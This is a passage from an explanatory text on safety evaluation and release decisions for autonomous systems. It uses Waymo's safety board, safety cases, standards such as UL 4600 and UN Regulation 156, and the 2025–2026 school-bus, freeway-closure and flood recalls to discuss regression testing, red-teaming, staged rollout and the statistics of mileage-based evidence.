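| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Hazard and threat analyses; a test for every requirement |
| Collisions | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; high-severity situations | Staged conflicts, simulations and past driving, compared with human benchmarks |
| Conduct on the road | Impeded progress; traffic rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Rates of improper stops and rule violations; review of notable events |
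| Known and new problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Bugs graded by their worst plausible outcome; open risks; live monitoring |

Waymo predicts collision risk by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out. It compares the result with a human crash rate and with earlier releases. The comparison with earlier releases is a regression test, though Favarò and colleagues don't publish a margin for it. A separate "hillclimbing report" tracks other measures from release to release, but only as background information.

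Each criterion has an owner, who runs the tests and reports on the candidate. A steering committee of senior managers turns the twelve reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final release decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to loosen them for a disappointing candidate. None of the robot companies discussed earlier has published comparable detail about who can stop a release.

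No formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. Still, a single event has blocked a whole deployment. The board can hardly avoid using judgment when the evidence ranges from crash rates to unfinished hazard analyses. But an outsider who doesn't know the targets can't tell whether a release met all twelve criteria or the board accepted a shortfall.

The Safety Board also decides how to introduce a release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, deploy in stages, cap the fleet's total mileage and distribute those miles among cities. A mileage cap limits exposure to faults that testing missed. If a fault causes harm once in a million miles on average, it has about a 10% chance of causing harm during a 100,000-mile stage.

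### Safety cases and the rules around them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes it as a formal explanation of how a company reached that conclusion. For the bin-picking robot, the top claim might be that version 2.4 is acceptable in a closed cell in this warehouse. Narrower claims, each with its own test result, would support it. One might be that the speed limit works independently of the model.

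Waymo's safety case has a branch for each of the twelve criteria, with an argument that the criterion is reasonable and that Waymo's method can show whether a candidate meets it. Safety experts who don't run those methods write the case, the method owners check the descriptions, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

Because the argument concerns the approval process, Waymo doesn't have to rewrite it for every release. Waymo gathers new evidence for each candidate, and monitoring on the road then shows whether the predictions behind the approval were right. New test methods usually start as background information and can later become formal criteria. This approach efficiently keeps the case current, but a gap in the process affects every release until someone notices it.

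UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, now in its third edition (2023). It describes what a developer's safety case should cover. Following it involves independent assessment and the use of safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. For version 2.4, one indicator could be the number of jars broken per 10,000 picks. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for driving or prescribe a particular test, so two companies could both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

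UN Regulation 156 links software versions to legal approval in countries that apply it, including the EU's members and Japan. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates. It must record which software versions each approved function uses, along with data, such as digests, for checking that the files are intact. Before an update, it must assess whether the change will affect an approved function or the vehicle's safe operation. If a change requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must change the identifier that links the software to the approval.

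The same idea would suit the bin-picking robot's release package. Regulation 156 governs how a manufacturer identifies, assesses and delivers an update, but it doesn't require a statistical comparison with the previous version. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, so it didn't affect the recalls below.

### The school-bus recall

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Using those predictions, the software sometimes wrongly treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and made it drive on.

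The dates come mainly from Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the faulty version, then deploys it broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it; Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
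| October | Waymo's engineers find the fault while investigating a rise in such events |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee orders a repair outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo deploys the repair in stages |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 cars |

A media report about an incident in Atlanta prompted the investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a car with nobody at the wheel stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off. Waymo knows of no collision caused by the fault.

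The repair reached the last car eight weeks after the first known case. The filing mentions no rollback, although the version before 20 August didn't have this fault. Austin's school district asked Waymo on 20 November to stop driving while students were boarding and leaving buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

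#### Violations after the repair

By 1 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, and it said one of them came after the repair. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the August fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Atlanta's six reported cases cover a period that began in May, three months before the faulty release. The cars probably had more than one problem with school buses, although Waymo and the districts may count events differently.

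A case on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes a car in Austin that correctly stopped for a bus. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

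In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 repair was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close in summer, and a violation can only lead to a citation if somebody records it. Knowing how many school buses the cars encountered would make the claim much easier to assess.

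#### What could have caught it

A signature check would have passed, because the cars were running the software Waymo had meant to install. Good version records later allowed Waymo to trace the behaviour to one release and identify the affected cars.

Of the three controls, a regression test had the best chance of catching this error. A replayed recording usually stops being valid once the car acts differently than it did in the recording. In this case the error was the decision to move off, so a recording of a car waiting at a bus would have remained valid until the error occurred. The test had to include the whole driving system, because a test of the new predictions alone could have shown an improvement and still missed their effect on the older feature.

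Ordinary test driving was a poor way to find the fault. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations work out to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Even a million miles of representative driving would have had about a 43% chance of producing no citations. Citations undercount the events, but testing on a few hundred recorded or simulated bus stops would still have taken far less effort.

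Red-teaming could probably have found it too. A tester who knew that the prediction method had changed could have placed other buses, emergency vehicles and impatient drivers around a stopped school bus. For the January case, the tester would have had to include the remote assistant. A simple test is to give the car a deliberately wrong "No" and see whether it drives on while its cameras still show the flashing lights.

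Waymo's own criteria cover both aims that came into conflict, with one criterion for impeded progress and another for traffic rules. A release can score well on each separately, yet respond wrongly when a car has to block traffic to obey the law. The bin-picking robot has a similar problem when a cautious grasp protects a jar but holds up the line, so its tests should include situations where speed and care conflict.

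### Faults that earlier versions shared

Comparing a new version with the incumbent can't expose a fault that both have. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed parts of freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers software dating back to March 2022, which suggests a longstanding weakness rather than one bad update.

The filing lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more there on 19 April, when cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In some cases the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, started installing a repair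 on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

These 13 events happened on only three days. Cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the events, like repeated attempts at one bin layout, amount to fewer than 13 independent observations. A repair therefore needs testing at many different closures.

After the June repair, Waymo's cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a second-hand account of a later filing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways, and that Waymo halted freeway driving across the country and filed another recall. Waymo was still working on the repair.

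Signing would not have helped with any of these incidents. A test that only required each candidate to be no worse than the deployed version would probably have passed it, because the deployed version had the same weakness. The release gate needed an absolute requirement with a minimum success rate, such as "the car does not enter a lane closed by cones". Red-teaming suited the problem because testers can vary the spacing of cones, hide signs and add a second hazard that makes the car more likely to enter the closed lane.

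Waymo responded differently to a failure on a flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted operations the same day, through weather controls and map changes, and decided on a recall four days later. Restricting where and when a system operates is quick and needs no new model. If version 2.3 of the picking robot started breaking one kind of jar, the warehouse could likewise send those jars to human pickers while the developer worked on a repair.

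Adversarial testing could have exposed the flood fault, but only if testers checked what the car did after detecting the water. This event would have counted as a success in a test that scored only flood recognition.

### Miles from an earlier version

Waymo's driving system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but that driving couldn't have revealed the school-bus fault because a release introduced it a month later.

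In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. If the cars have no failures, the calculation is the same as the earlier one for broken jars, with miles in place of episodes.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. The table also shows the time needed at two million miles a week, Waymo's rate in late 2025.

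| Claim about the cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles, 2.6 years | 3.9 million miles, 2 weeks | 1.6 million miles, 6 days |
| 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion miles, over a century | 161 million miles, 1.5 years | 65 million miles, 7 to 8 months |

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so the software must stay the same, or at least equally safe, throughout. Waymo began replacing the August release after 11 weeks, during which the fleet drove about 22 million miles. Even if the August release had driven all those miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would have been about 12 times the human rate.

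Comparing two versions is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the old version causes injuries at the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles and the new one causes 20% more. With the same 95% confidence and 80% power, detecting the difference would take about 440 million miles per version. A fleet of this size would need more than eight years to drive them all.

The obvious reply is that most updates change only part of the system, so some of the old miles should count:

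effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

The weight w on the old miles would be 1 if the update couldn't affect the risk, and 0 if the old record were irrelevant. With 22 million new miles and 100 million old ones, the weighted total is 122 million at w = 1 and 32 million at w = 0.1. Because w depends on what the update changed, it can't be estimated from the old miles.

Waymo makes a similar judgment without publishing a weight. Favarò and colleagues combine tests of the candidate with road data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant", and how much they rely on the old data depends on the size of the change. Simulation makes it possible to test the candidate on thousands of old conflicts without waiting for them to happen again. After approval, the company monitors whether the first cars perform as predicted.

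This answer is reasonable, but the school-bus fault shows how the judgment can fail. The feature for yielding to priority vehicles had existed before August, so a reviewer could easily have considered its old record still relevant, but a change to the predictions it used made that record misleading. Decisions to keep old data, like decisions to reuse test results, should account for everything that affects a behaviour.

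Staged rollout helps only if the early stages include enough of the risky situations. If 5% of Waymo's fleet had run the August version for two weeks, those cars would have driven about 200,000 miles. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, the chance of seeing even one citation would have been about 15%. A developer could instead require a minimum number of school-bus encounters before expanding the rollout, whatever the mileage.

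A robot developer may find this easier for common failures. If 100 robots each make 10,000 picks a week, installing version 2.4 on five of them gives the developer 50,000 picks in a week, enough to detect a 5-point drop in success with jars if jars are a reasonable share of the work. The developer should choose the five at random and compare them with robots that keep version 2.3 over the same days. If it chooses the warehouse with the most careful staff and the sturdiest jars, the first stage may go well but provide little evidence about the other 95 robots.
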